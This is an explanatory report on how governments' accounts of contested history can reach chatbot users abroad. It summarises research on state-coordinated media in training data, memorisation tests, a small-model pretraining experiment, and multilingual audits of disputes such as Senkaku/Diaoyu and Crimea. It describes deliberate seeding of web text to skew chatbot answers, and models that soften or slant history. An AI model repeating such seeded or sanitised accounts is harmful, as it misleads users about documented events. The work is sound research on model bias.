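# Chatbots as channels of cross-border state influence on contested history

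## How a government's account of history can reach a chatbot user abroad

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best-known chatbots, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and the assistant of the Chinese company DeepSeek, have users in many countries, so people in Jakarta and Warsaw can ask the same system the same question about the past. Some of these questions are about contested history, meaning past events or historical claims on which governments publicly disagree, such as what the Japanese army did at Nanjing in 1937, who owns the Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands, or how the war in Ukraine began.

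Governments have long promoted their own versions of contested historical events abroad through radio stations, news agencies and cultural institutes. Listeners to a foreign state's radio station can usually find out who runs it, but a chatbot's answer doesn't show when its wording comes from a ministry. The sociologist Brandon Stewart says in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that language models "separate the message from the messenger". How often this happens with contested history, and whether it changes what people abroad believe, are empirical questions. They apply equally to slants towards Washington's, Tokyo's, Beijing's or Moscow's account.

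### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, which produces text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates the training with a sentence that stops before saying which way a woman turned instead of left. Early in training, the model fills the gap more or less at random. After millions of sentences, it fills it with "right", "around" or "back". The trained model keeps a very large set of numbers, called weights, that reflect patterns in how words go together, rather than a library of documents to consult. When someone asks about 1937, the model strings together likely words, and what is likely depends on which accounts of 1937 the training text contained and how often. Several continuations are usually plausible, so the same question can bring different answers on different tries, and one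 screenshot of a strange answer proves little.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of the model behind a chatbot into stages. In pretraining, the first stage, developers train the model for weeks or months on a huge body of text, most of it from the internet. Later, in post-training, they shape how the model answers. They may train it further on a chosen set of examples, or reward the answers that human raters prefer. The techniques that make a model polite can also change how it answers questions about a massacre.

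The developer then adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation and that users do not normally see. In *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Anthropic tells its model to be cautious about sharing opinions on contested political topics and to give a fair overview of existing positions. A system prompt can also supply facts. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its models to comply with US export controls, which the Commerce Department lifted later that month. The training data for another model, Claude Opus 5, ended before these events, so Anthropic added a short account of them to that model's system prompt, with an instruction to confirm it matter-of-factly. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the passage. The notice looks harmless, but it shows that a developer can put a chosen account of a government's conduct in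 front of every user by adding one paragraph. Outsiders can check only some of this text because, as Willison also found, Anthropic leaves parts of the instructions unpublished.

Many chatbots can also use retrieval, which means looking up documents or web pages when a user asks a question and basing the answer on them. They do not always do so. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that, in tests with more than 600 prompts about the US midterm elections, two of the company's models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time. A question about 1937 less obviously requires current information, so the chatbot may well answer from its weights alone, with no links for the reader to check.

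All these steps result in a chatbot's default answer, which it gives when a person asks a plain question without telling it to take a side or persuade. People who never asked for a state's version of history would encounter it there, if at all, so the default answer has to be distinguished from what a model will write on request. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) tested five medium-sized models on 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. With neutral prompts, between 11% and 32% of a model's responses were no closer to the documented account than to the revisionist one. When the prompts explicitly asked for the revisionist version, the range rose to between 81% and 97%. This increase measures how readily the models follow users' instructions.

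### Four routes from a state to an answer

The most direct route is law. A government with authority over a developer can require some answers and forbid others, and the company can comply through post-training, filters or standing instructions. Much of the worry about DeepSeek, whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, arose because the company answers to Chinese regulators. The United States offers a milder example. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reports, President Trump signed an order barring federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", in which he singled out diversity programmes as a threat. The order governs purchases and has little to do with history, but it gives a company that wants federal contracts a reason to adjust its model, and the company may well sell the same model in Europe and Asia. Both kinds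 of rule are deliberate, but a government may intend them only for its own citizens or offices and affect users abroad unintentionally.

A state can also affect a model it does not regulate, through text that ends up in the training data. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude that state-coordinated media already affects commercial models this way. They use the term for news text that a government has scripted or curated, whichever outlet prints it, and avoid "propaganda" because people use that word to attack media they dislike. Publishers have more influence on models if they publish a great deal, repeat the same phrases and charge nothing. OpenAI does not intentionally gather text from behind paywalls, and Waight and colleagues note that state-owned outlets often have no paywall. A ministry's free bulletin is therefore more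 likely to enter the training data than a subscription newspaper's investigation of that ministry. Censorship adds to this imbalance by removing critical text before anyone can collect it.

A government's account can reach chatbot users abroad without anyone planning it. An editor who printed a ministry's script in 2005 was not thinking about language models. The same can happen with text from any institution that publishes large amounts of consistent, free material, including the press offices of democracies.

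The third route is retrieval. If a chatbot searches the web to answer a question about a border war, the pages it finds may include a state broadcaster's report or a foreign ministry's "historical background". Again, this can happen through ordinary publishing, without anyone targeting chatbots. The risk is greatest in a data void, a question that few reliable pages cover, because the chatbot then draws on poor sources. The question might concern an obscure frontier skirmish, or a newly invented atrocity that only its inventor has written about. Even good sources do not remove the risk entirely. Ortu and colleagues point to earlier work on the war in Ukraine in which models picked up false claims from reputable articles that had merely cited them.

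The remaining route is deliberate seeding, which means publishing text on the web so that chatbots will learn or retrieve it. McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, argued in 2025 that state-backed outlets increasingly imitate legitimate media, often chiefly to infect AI models with false claims (quoted in Hendrix 2026, *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*). Seeded text reaches a model through pretraining or retrieval, like everything else on the web, and differs only in the publisher's purpose. That purpose is hard to infer from the text, since the same article could be meant for human readers or for a better place in Google's results. An accusation of seeding therefore needs evidence about the publisher, such as internal documents, public boasts, or a network of sites with thousands of articles and almost no visitors.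 A chatbot repeating the claim is evidence that the text reached the model, but not of why someone published it.

### Documented events and open disputes

Contested history covers two different things, and a good answer looks different in each.

States sometimes deny or soften well-documented events. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals and spread radiation over the surrounding villages, in what is now called the Kyshtym disaster. Soviet officials kept silent or spoke of a small industrial accident, and they dismissed reports of radiation as rumours or foreign lies. The Soviet government admitted the explosion in 1989, and nobody now seriously doubts it. An accurate chatbot answer describes the explosion, the contamination and the evacuations, and can add that the state hid them for decades. Ortu and colleagues, who use this case as their worked example, grade departures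 from the documented account on a four-step scale. The worst answers present the state's version as fact. Sanitised answers, the next step up, mention the event but omit its worst facts. The third step is false balance, which treats the documented and official versions as equally valid. The mildest departure is an answer that admits the core facts with some hedging.

Other historical disputes have no agreed answer. Japan administers the Senkaku Islands, uninhabited islands in the East China Sea that China calls Diaoyu, but China and Taiwan also claim them. DeepSeek's answer about the islands has already drawn a complaint in Japan. A chatbot can get many facts about surveys, treaties and patrols right or wrong, but no court has ruled on ownership, and no newly opened archive would oblige Japan or China to give way. An answer that simply says the islands belong to one claimant is therefore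 slanted, and a fair account of the rival claims is about as accurate as an answer can be.

Not everyone would see even an answer that sets out both claims to the islands as neutral, because Japan's official position is that there is no sovereignty dispute to resolve. The choice of name, Senkaku or Diaoyu, raises the same difficulty.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's model should behave, calls for factual accuracy on politically sensitive topics and for several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". Deciding which standard applies to a question is difficult, and that is often exactly what governments dispute. A state that denies a massacre gains a lot if a chatbot treats the massacre as only one version of events, while a state with a territorial claim gains if the chatbot treats the claim as settled. Many topics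 also include both settled facts and disputed questions. The killings at Nanjing are documented, but governments dispute the number of dead. The date of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine is a matter of record, but people argue about the causes of the war. A study that scores a whole answer as right or wrong will misjudge such cases.

### What must hold for influence to occur

A government's account of history can change minds abroad through a chatbot only if five conditions hold in sequence. Researchers test these conditions with different kinds of study, and each kind has a typical gap.

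| Link in the chain | Studies that can test it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The state affects the model | Searches of open training data; experiments that train a model on state text; records of laws and orders | Developers disclose little about the data behind commercial models |
| The default answers change | Audits of deployed systems | Nobody has a copy of the same model without the state's influence |
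| People abroad ask and read | Usage surveys and collections of real chats | General figures on chatbot use may say little about questions on history |
| Their beliefs shift | Experiments that assign people at random to different answers | Participants read the answers because a researcher asked them to |
| The shift lasts | Follow-up questions weeks or months later; research on older media, such as foreign broadcasts | People meet many other sources in between |

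An audit puts a fixed set of questions to a deployed system and scores the answers. Ideally, auditors would compare the model with a version free of the state's influence, but no such version exists, so they look for substitutes. One is the same model's answers in another language. The difference between its answers to the same question in two languages is called the language gap. If the answers are more favorable to a government in that government's own language, the cause may be the local press, but it may also be something else, such as what ordinary people write in that language. Even a gap caused by the state may not affect many users abroad, because chatbots normally reply in the language of the question. A slant confined to answers in Chinese can reach readers in Taiwan, Singapore and Chinese communities elsewhere, but not readers who ask in Spanish.

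Many auditors measure favourability, or how well an answer portrays a government, usually by comparing two answers and picking the more flattering one. This catches latent bias, which is a slant in default answers that no user asked for. The slant is often in framing or emphasis rather than false statements, so an ordinary fact-check would miss it. But a flattering answer can still be correct, and an answer can match a government's account because the account is true.

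A chatbot can also get history wrong without repeating a government's account. In the study by Ortu and colleagues, one model was asked for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident of 1957 and invented a dam breach that swept away whole villages. The label omitted the actual explosion at a nuclear facility, but the flood was not the Soviet version either. An audit that counts every falsehood as a sign of state influence would wrongly include this fabrication.

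Most large audits use one language model as a judge to score another's answers, because paying people to read tens of thousands of answers would cost too much. The scores depend heavily on the judge. Ortu and colleagues had three judge models grade the same neutral-prompt answers from GPT-4.1 mini. One judge rated 8% of the answers as departing from the documented account, and another rated 28% that way. All three agreed on which of the five tested models did best and which did worst, so comparisons between models deserve more trust than any single percentage. The reference accounts also call for some caution, because the researchers compiled them from scholarly and archival sources without professional historians.

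Strong evidence for one link cannot make up for a missing link. Even if auditors have established beyond doubt that a chatbot's answers are slanted, the slant changes nobody's mind abroad unless people there ask the question. An experiment that uses a persuasive answer written by researchers does not show whether any deployed chatbot gives that answer by default. The last link is probably the hardest to test, because participants who read one slanted answer may forget it within weeks, while people who use the same chatbot for years may see the same slant many times.

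## State-scripted news in training data and its effect on answers

A government's text can influence a model through pretraining only if it is in the training data. In a paper published in *Nature* in May 2026, Waight and colleagues traced the Chinese government's text from newspapers into training data, then looked for its effects in chatbot answers. Five of their six studies concern China, partly because its media controls are strong and partly because researchers can identify many of the articles the state has scripted. The sixth compares 37 other countries.

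### Scripted articles in open training data

The Publicity Department of the Chinese Communist Party sends scripts to newspapers, and both party and commercial papers print them. In earlier work, members of the team identified 530,694 articles from 2012 to 2022 that probably followed such a directive. The team added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought, and counted both collections as Chinese state-coordinated media.

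OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers searched CulturaX, a public substitute. It is a cleaned, multilingual collection of web pages from Common Crawl, a web archive that developers often use for training. The Chinese part of CulturaX has about 189 million documents. The researchers scored how much the five-word sequences in each document overlapped with those in the state-coordinated articles, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the same sequences), and counted 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants then read a sample of pairs. Among pairs that only just passed the threshold, one assistant judged that 86% showed copying, either from one text to the other or from a shared source, and the other judged that 95% did.

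About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, matched state-coordinated articles. The same kind of search for text from Chinese Wikipedia matched only 0.13%, so the state-coordinated articles had about 12 times as many matches. The paper's more prominent figure, 41 times, is based on a comparison with pages hosted on Wikipedia's own site, which leaves out Wikipedia text copied to other sites.

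The rate also varies widely by topic. Pages about football or the weather matched at roughly the average rate. For pages that mention political leaders or institutions, the rate ran from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Training on Chinese web pages about the Communist Party therefore exposes a model to far more of the state's wording than the overall rate of 1.64% suggests.

Only 12% of the matching pages came from a known government or news site. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotech company's site, a machine manufacturer's site, and a site for reading novels. Most matching pages shared only some passages with a state-coordinated article, and many were jumbles of unrelated text.

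The origin of state text gets lost as the text is copied. A commercial newspaper prints a script under its own name, a company's website copies a few paragraphs, and a web crawler collects the page. Training then turns the text into small changes in a model's weights, with no record of where a phrase came from. Waight and colleagues describe this as laundering, because readers see apparently objective text with no sign of the government behind it. The copying also makes filtering difficult, since a developer who blocked every Chinese government and news site on the researchers' list would still admit almost nine in ten of the matching pages. None of the six studies tests whether people trust a claim more when they cannot see its source, so the effect of laundering on readers is a risk that has not been measured.

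### Phrases that commercial models can complete

The public data show what a developer could easily have collected. To test whether OpenAI and Anthropic had trained on such text, the researchers relied on the fact that language models memorise a little of their training text, especially passages that recur often. They picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated media from other Chinese web pages, and about as many that were typical of ordinary pages. They gave five models the first ten words of each phrase and compared each model's continuation with the original, allowing for small differences such as punctuation.

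The models, three from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the ordinary phrases. These percentages do not measure how much of the training data came from the state, because even text that was certainly in a model's training data usually cannot be extracted.

Official Chinese is full of set expressions, so a model might guess how a slogan ends. The researchers checked how many different continuations each phrase's opening had in a sample of CulturaX. Only one continuation appeared for 44% of the openings of ordinary phrases, compared with about 6% for state phrases. The state phrases were therefore harder to guess, so guessing is unlikely to explain the result.

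A further test used three-sentence passages from articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. The researchers gave each of five models the first half of 6,499 such passages. The models produced 50 successful completions in total, covering 37 different passages. Some of these are weak evidence. A report on the launch of a cargo spacecraft repeats its own photo caption, so a model could finish it by copying from the prompt. Another passage announces several laws that Xi signed in August 2020, and the prompt breaks off after the first. GPT-4o and Claude Opus correctly named the second law. GPT-4 used the right official wording but named the wrong law, and still passed the test. The results make it very likely that commercial models were trained on Chinese state text, but give little indication of how much.

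### Training a small model on scripted news

State text in the training data might still not affect the answers. Testing this by training a large commercial model both with and without the text would be enormously expensive, so Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13b, a small Meta model with publicly downloadable weights, on Chinese documents. Llama 2's original training data contained very little Chinese, so it probably included almost no Chinese state media.

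The researchers trained three versions of the model. The first was trained on scripted news. The second was trained on newspaper articles that the state controlled but had not scripted, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length. The third was trained on ordinary Chinese web pages, excluding those that overlapped with state-coordinated media. Each version and the original model then went through the same short post-training, mostly in English, so that they could answer questions. At regular intervals, the researchers asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o judged whether the new version's answer or the original's was more favourable to China. If the training had made no difference, each would be chosen about half the time.

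After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new version gave the more favourable answer in nearly 80% of the comparisons. The unscripted articles and the web pages also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

Answers to the question "Is China an autocracy?" give an example of such a shift. The original model answered that China is an autocratic country with power concentrated in the central government. After training on 64,000 examples from ordinary web pages, the model still called China autocratic and said that the Communist Party leads its government. After training on the same number of unscripted newspaper articles, it answered that China is not autocratic and described the political system as a hybrid. The version trained on scripted news also answered that China is not autocratic, but added that it is a democratic country and that Chinese socialism "fully reflects people's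 democracy", which matches the party's vocabulary as well as its conclusion. The last two answers are the most informative comparison, because both versions were trained on state-controlled newspaper articles on similar topics.

Single examples can mislead, so the average over 144 questions is much better evidence. When the researchers asked whether local elections in China are fair, all four models answered yes, at least to some extent. The answer from the model trained on unscripted newspaper articles was the most critical, and included the point that the government may influence the results. The answer from the model trained on ordinary web pages credited China with a multi-party electoral system.

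The researchers repeated the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and reached the same conclusion. The effect became smaller when they translated the post-training examples into Chinese, which suggests that developers can reduce the slant after pretraining. The experiment may exaggerate the effect, because the Chinese articles came last in pretraining and text used late in training tends to influence a model more.

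### How the effect spreads between languages

How far the effect spreads between languages seems to depend on their tokens, which are the words, parts of words or single characters a model uses to build text. Training on a Chinese article mainly changes how the model continues Chinese text. English uses different tokens, so the article affects English answers less, though the experiment found some effect in English too.

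Languages that share characters with Chinese fall in between. Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional characters, many of which are identical to the simplified ones used in mainland China. Japanese also writes many words with characters that came from China. Korean mostly uses its own alphabet and shares fewer tokens with Chinese. When the researchers used other languages to question the model trained on scripted news, its answers shifted most in traditional Chinese and Japanese, less in Korean, and least in Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. Vietnamese has borrowed many words from Chinese but writes them in the Latin alphabet, so a shared script seems to matter more than a shared vocabulary.

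This spillover could carry state influence across borders. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea all have disputes with Beijing over history. Few people in Japan read mainland Chinese newspapers, but a chatbot could pass on traces of their coverage in fluent Japanese. However, the experiment used a small model trained on little text in any Asian language. Commercial models are trained on a great deal of Japanese journalism, which may well outweigh the Chinese text, and the experiment cannot show whether the spillover would still occur in them.

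### The same questions in Chinese and English

If Chinese state media has affected commercial models in the same way, those models should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. The researchers first tested this in a preregistered study of GPT-3.5. They asked it 70 questions about China in both languages, including whether Mao Zedong was a dictator and whether the National People's Congress is a "rubber stamp". They then translated the answers so that each pair was in one language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which answer came from which prompt, chose the more positive answer in each pair.

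On average, 75.3% of the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable. For 191 questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. These percentages measure how consistently one answer is more favourable, not how large the difference is, so a slightly warmer adjective in every answer could produce a high score.

In a larger audit, the researchers asked 828 questions about six countries and used models to judge the answers. The Chinese prompt produced the more favourable answer about China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. The figures were 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, so the more capable model in each pair had the wider language gap. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, possibly because Chinese state media often defends friendly authoritarian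 governments. There was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. To check the judges, the researchers had three assistants label a sample of the answers, and correcting the estimates accordingly barely changed the results.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 also answered the same questions in both languages, and DeepSeek-R1 gave the more favourable answer about China 99% of the time. This comparison cannot separate the effect of Chinese regulation from that of DeepSeek's choice of training data.

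Because questions that researchers invent may differ from those people ask, the team took 822 Chinese prompts about Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that people shared in return for free access. A *Nature* referee pointed out that such volunteers may be unusual, so the team added 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

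WildChat also gives a rough idea of how people use chatbots for politics. In 98 Chinese conversations about Chinese politics, the researchers counted 46 users who wanted the model to write something, such as a school essay, and 29 who wanted information or an opinion. The published examples are mostly about the present, including requests to assess the former premier Li Keqiang and to explain why Chongqing is China's safest city, though one user asked how Leninism, Stalinism, Trotskyism and Marxism differ.

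### Press freedom in 37 countries

In the last study, Waight and colleagues tested whether the Chinese pattern holds elsewhere. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so that the local press probably supplies much of the text in that language. The sample ranges from Norway and Sweden to Vietnam and Turkmenistan. It excludes Russia and languages that many countries share, such as English, Spanish and Arabic.

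Researchers asked four models about 134 questions on each country's political system, institutions and leaders, both in the national language and in English. They then compared the difference in favourability between the two sets of answers with the country's score on Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index. Answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the country than the English ones where the press is less free. In the countries with the freest press, the national-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones or slightly less so.

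Some countries that are not dictatorships also have low press freedom. India, Türkiye and Pakistan were in the lowest of the index's five bands, along with Vietnam, Tajikistan and Turkmenistan.

The researchers also asked about the United States and China in all 37 languages. The relationship with press freedom largely disappeared, which suggests that the languages of countries with less press freedom do not simply make models more favourable to every government. But in those languages, the models were somewhat more favourable to China than they were in English. This could reflect friendly coverage of China in those countries' media, though the researchers did not trace the cause.

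A side study on childhood vaccines offers a clearer case of official text from one country, the United States, reaching people in others. The researchers collected 1,128 official recommendations from 59 countries, each giving the age for a particular vaccine dose, and asked three models in each country's main language for the right age. The models gave the American age 65% to 78% of the time, partly because many countries recommend the same ages. Where a country's advice differed, they still gave the American age 51% to 69% of the time. They gave the country's own advice more often when nearly all speakers of the language lived there. In some answers the models named the national health ministry as their source without being asked, so the origin of official text is not always lost.

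### The 2026 rerun

The models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, so Waight and colleagues built a companion site that repeats the memorisation test, the Chinese-English comparison and the cross-country audit with models current in 2026. The main findings held. In the new audit, which covered 38 countries, lower press freedom went with answers that were more pro-government relative to English. The correlation was about -0.89, which is very close on a scale from -1 to 1, but it measures how regular the pattern is, not how strong the slant is in any one answer. Every current model they tested was more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

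The newer models also completed many more of the state phrases, which shows that two years of work on safety and data quality have not removed state media from the training data. The increase does not show that developers now use a greater share of it, because larger models memorise more of everything, and their completion rates for ordinary web text rose too.

In another comparison, the team compared nine current models in pairs, using the same language for each, and combined the results into a ranking. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked as the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English. Spot checks of its English answers found party slogans such as "whole-process people's democracy". People abroad can therefore encounter this slant without reading Chinese.

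### Other explanations

The cross-country result is a correlation, so something else that tends to accompany an unfree press could explain it. Countries with little press freedom may also have less text online or stronger taboos against criticising the nation. Waight and colleagues reply that the pattern persists when they use other measures of media freedom, and when they compare against Spanish or Chinese instead of English, with one exception among the models. They also rely on the Chinese studies for a mechanism. They argue that each of their six results could have another cause, but that state control of the media explains all six better than any rival explanation. That inference is reasonable for China, where they traced the text itself. For Tajikistan or Türkiye, they have only the pattern in the models' answers, because they did not search the training data.

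The contents of commercial training sets remain unknown. A *Nature* referee objected that the Llama experiment trained a small model almost entirely on propaganda, so the change in its answers was unsurprising and was weak evidence about commercial systems, which are trained on a vast mixture of text. The researchers replied that state text makes up a large share of Chinese pages on leaders and institutions, and that they had trained other versions on ordinary pages and unscripted news for comparison, but they conceded that the experiment is only suggestive. Together, the memorisation tests and the experiment show that commercial models have been trained on state text and that such text can shift a model's answers, but not how much of GPT-4o's language gap it caused.

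The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that Chinese writing about China may be favourable without state direction. The researchers' best evidence against this is the contrast between scripted and unscripted news in the Llama experiment, since both were in Chinese and on similar topics. But ordinary web pages also made the model more favourable, so part of the gap in commercial models probably comes from Chinese text in general. It is hard to say how much of that text is favourable spontaneously, because state censors have already removed critical pages from the Chinese internet.

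A language gap also doesn't show which language's answers are slanted. The researchers treat English as a reasonable baseline because it dominates the training data and models seem to use it internally when they work in other languages. But English-language coverage of China is not neutral. American and British media have their own preoccupations, and a model that repeats them in English would widen the gap just as one that repeats Chinese state media in Chinese would. The Spanish comparison guards against this in the 37 countries, but the main Chinese audits compare Chinese only with English. As the researchers note, a company could also close the gap by translating every question behind the scenes, and the matching answers would still carry the influence of powerful institutions.

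### From political leaders to past events

The questions in these studies are about leaders, institutions and political systems. They cover the past mainly through dead or retired leaders, including Mao, Stalin, Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt. Some questions are about whether a leader was a dictator or did more good than harm, but none are about what happened at Nanjing, who started the Korean War or who owns the Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands. Türkiye and Armenia are both in the 37-country sample, but no question mentions the mass killing of Armenians in 1915.

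The memorised passages are a little closer to the subject of contested history. Claude Opus completed part of a text about the Communist Party's official summary of its first hundred years, which is plainly a state's account of history. It also completed an announcement about the 70th anniversary of victory in the war against Japan, but the part it reproduced only lists the days off work.

There are good reasons to expect the same mechanism to work for some historical topics. Official accounts of wars and founding leaders are often plentiful and repetitive, since governments restate them at every anniversary. Waight and colleagues also expect an institution to have more influence when it writes in a language that is scarce in the training data and largely confined to one country. The effect appeared in Chinese even though Chinese is common online. An official account of a border conflict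 in Turkmen or Tajik could face even less competition from other sources.

But the effect can't be assumed to be the same size for historical questions as for political ones. In the 37-country study, the differences were much smaller for questions about individual leaders than for those about countries and institutions, especially with the Claude models, which tend to avoid judging politicians. This result is hard to interpret because half of the leaders were opposition figures, but it shows that the slant depends on the kind of question. The slant may also be smaller for well-documented events. Training data covers the Nanjing massacre in many languages, and a question about what happened there has a factual answer, unlike "Is Xi Jinping a good leader?"

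Favourability is also the wrong measure for much of history. A more flattering answer about the Great Leap Forward might leave out the famine, or report it and add a sentence about industrial growth. A judge who only picks the more favourable answer would not distinguish between the two. Omission is especially hard to study with these methods, because the researchers searched for text that the state had put into the training data, while censorship removes text. For an event such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, the missing text may matter more than state-scripted news.

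## Audits that ask the same question in several languages

Waight and colleagues found that commercial models describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, but most of their questions were about politics rather than history. Other researchers have focused more closely on contested history, asking chatbots about disputed islands, famines, genocides and wars in two or more languages. Most of these audits are much smaller, and they measure different things. Some check answers against an expert's account of what happened, while others record whose claim an answer supports or count which names appear.

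### Building the audit

An audit's result depends largely on which events it covers. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) uses current land disputes between countries from a Wikipedia list. For *Same question, different history* (2026), Guey, Zhang and colleagues set a rule for selecting disputed inventions before they collected any answers. Most auditors rely on their own judgement. Ortu and colleagues drew 84% of their 500 events from seven countries. They left out Türkiye because other countries in the set already covered genocide denial, but this removed the obvious country for testing denial of the Armenian genocide. Auditors who start from a list of known false claims get an error rate for those claims, and the same chatbot may do much better or worse on history in general.

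The questions must mean the same thing in every language. Li and colleagues used Google Translate to put one template, "Is XX a territory of YY or ZZ?", into 49 languages. They translated the place names separately and then inserted them, so that the program could not word one dispute differently from another. Even so, a chatbot can misread a single term. *Whose story wins?* (Pelevina and Mervaala, 2026) asked in Finnish who was responsible for "climate obstructionism", and ChatGPT and DeepSeek took the Finnish word to mean obstructing climate change itself, nearly the opposite of the intended meaning. The researchers noticed and added the English term in brackets. In a large automated audit, the same error could be mistaken for a striking difference between languages.

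Chatbots also vary in how they answer the same question, so an auditor who asks once in Russian and once in English may mistake chance for an effect of language. In *Stochastic lies*, Makhortykh, Sydorova and colleagues (2024) put 28 questions about the war in Ukraine to three chatbots four times each in October 2023. Two runs of the same chatbot could differ in accuracy on more than half of the questions. The problem seemed smaller by April 2025. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found that repeated answers from ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok differed in only 3–4% of cases, and Gemini's in 17%. However, they recorded only whether an answer supported a false claim, and a two-way score leaves less room for disagreement.

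The larger audits use language models to classify the answers, and these judge models do well on simple questions. Guey and colleagues had two models check whether each answer named a given inventor, and the two agreed on 98.4% of about 190,000 decisions. They agreed only 79.1% of the time on whether an answer treated credit for the invention as settled, partly disputed or fully open. Ortu and colleagues compared three judge models with five people on a sample of 30 answers. The models' majority verdict matched the people's in 86.2% of cases, but the people agreed with one another only moderately.

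A judge may also be better in some languages than in others. In the safety tests reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), model and human labels differed by more than 5% in six of ten languages. An auditor could therefore mistake a judge's weakness in a language for a weakness in the chatbot. One way to avoid this is to translate every answer into English before the judge reads it, as *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) does for disputes that include the one between Greece and Türkiye over islands in the Aegean. But the translation program may strengthen or weaken the euphemism that the auditor is looking for.

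### Softened answers in the 500-event benchmark

The benchmark by Ortu and colleagues covers far more contested events than any of the multilingual audits, but nobody has yet run it in several languages. Its results still help show what kind of error an auditor should look for. Under neutral prompts, Grok-3-mini departed from the documented account least often (10.6% of answers) and Mistral-7B most often (31.6%). Outright endorsement of the revisionist account made up only 0.8% to 4.2% of those non-factual answers, depending on the model.

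Far more often, the models softened the event or left out its worst facts. This accounted for 54.5% of GPT-4.1 mini's non-factual answers and 44.3% of Mistral-7B's. Grok-3-mini instead more often presented the documented and revisionist accounts as equally valid. Ortu and colleagues give the examples of a genocide described as "population displacement during conflict" and a state-made famine described as "agricultural difficulties". A fact-checker could pass both phrases, and a reader who had never heard of the events would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

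The format of the request made a large difference. Requests for social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches produced the most non-factual answers, while requests for fact checks, structured data records and textbook passages produced the fewest. An audit made up only of plain questions may therefore miss many of the softened answers that a teacher or museum would get.

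The results by country call for more caution. The rate was 22.7% for events in the United Kingdom, compared with 11.4% for Germany and 12.2% for Russia, so the problem extends beyond the histories of dictatorships. Iran had the highest rate, but the dataset contains only one Iranian event.

### Territorial disputes

Li and colleagues built the first large multilingual test of this kind in 2023. It covers 251 disputed territories, with 726 multiple-choice questions in English and in the languages of the countries that claim each territory. Their main measure, the bias score, is (*C* − *N*) / *N*, where *C* is how often the model names the country that controls the territory when asked in that country's language, and *N* is how often it does so when asked in the other claimants' languages. The score would be zero if the language made no difference on average. For GPT-4, *C* was 76.9% and *N*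 was 63.2%, a score of about 22%.

The researchers scored answers against who actually controls a territory, because they had no agreed answer about who rightfully owns it. A model that always named the occupying power in every language would get a perfect score for consistency.

Such a gap can be a matter of emphasis, as GPT-4's answers about Crimea show. The researchers asked the model, in Russian and in Ukrainian, whether the peninsula was a territory of Russia or of Ukraine. It did not refuse in either language, because the instructions required it to pick a country. In Russian it chose Russia and added a note that Ukraine's claim has international recognition. In Ukrainian it chose Ukraine and added that the annexation was illegal. The two answers do not contradict each other on the facts, since Russia has controlled Crimea since 2014 and most governments regard it as Ukrainian. But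 each answer presents one side's position as the verdict and leaves the other consideration to the note, if it mentions it at all, so someone who reads only the first line sees only one side's position.

Changing the instructions changed the size of the gap. When the researchers told GPT-4 to answer as a UN peacekeeper, it chose Ukraine in both languages, and its bias score across all the disputes fell from about 22% to 10%. When they told it to answer as a citizen of the claimant country, the score rose to about 34%. For some disputes, GPT-4's answers did not differ by language even under the plain instructions. It assigned the Golan Heights to Israel in both Hebrew and Arabic, and Taiwan to the Republic of China in both traditional and simplified Chinese.

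These results come from GPT-4, which has long been out of date. The test also didn't allow answers that set out both claims, which a chatbot can give when it answers freely.

In *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, Kim and Kim (2025) also allowed open answers. They asked five models about four East Asian disputes in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English, and people scored the answers. Two disputes are over islands, Senkaku/Diaoyu and the islets that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima. The third is about whether the ancient kingdom of Goguryeo belongs to Korean or Chinese history. The fourth is about the "comfort women", many of them Korean, whom the Japanese military forced into sexual slavery during the Second World War.

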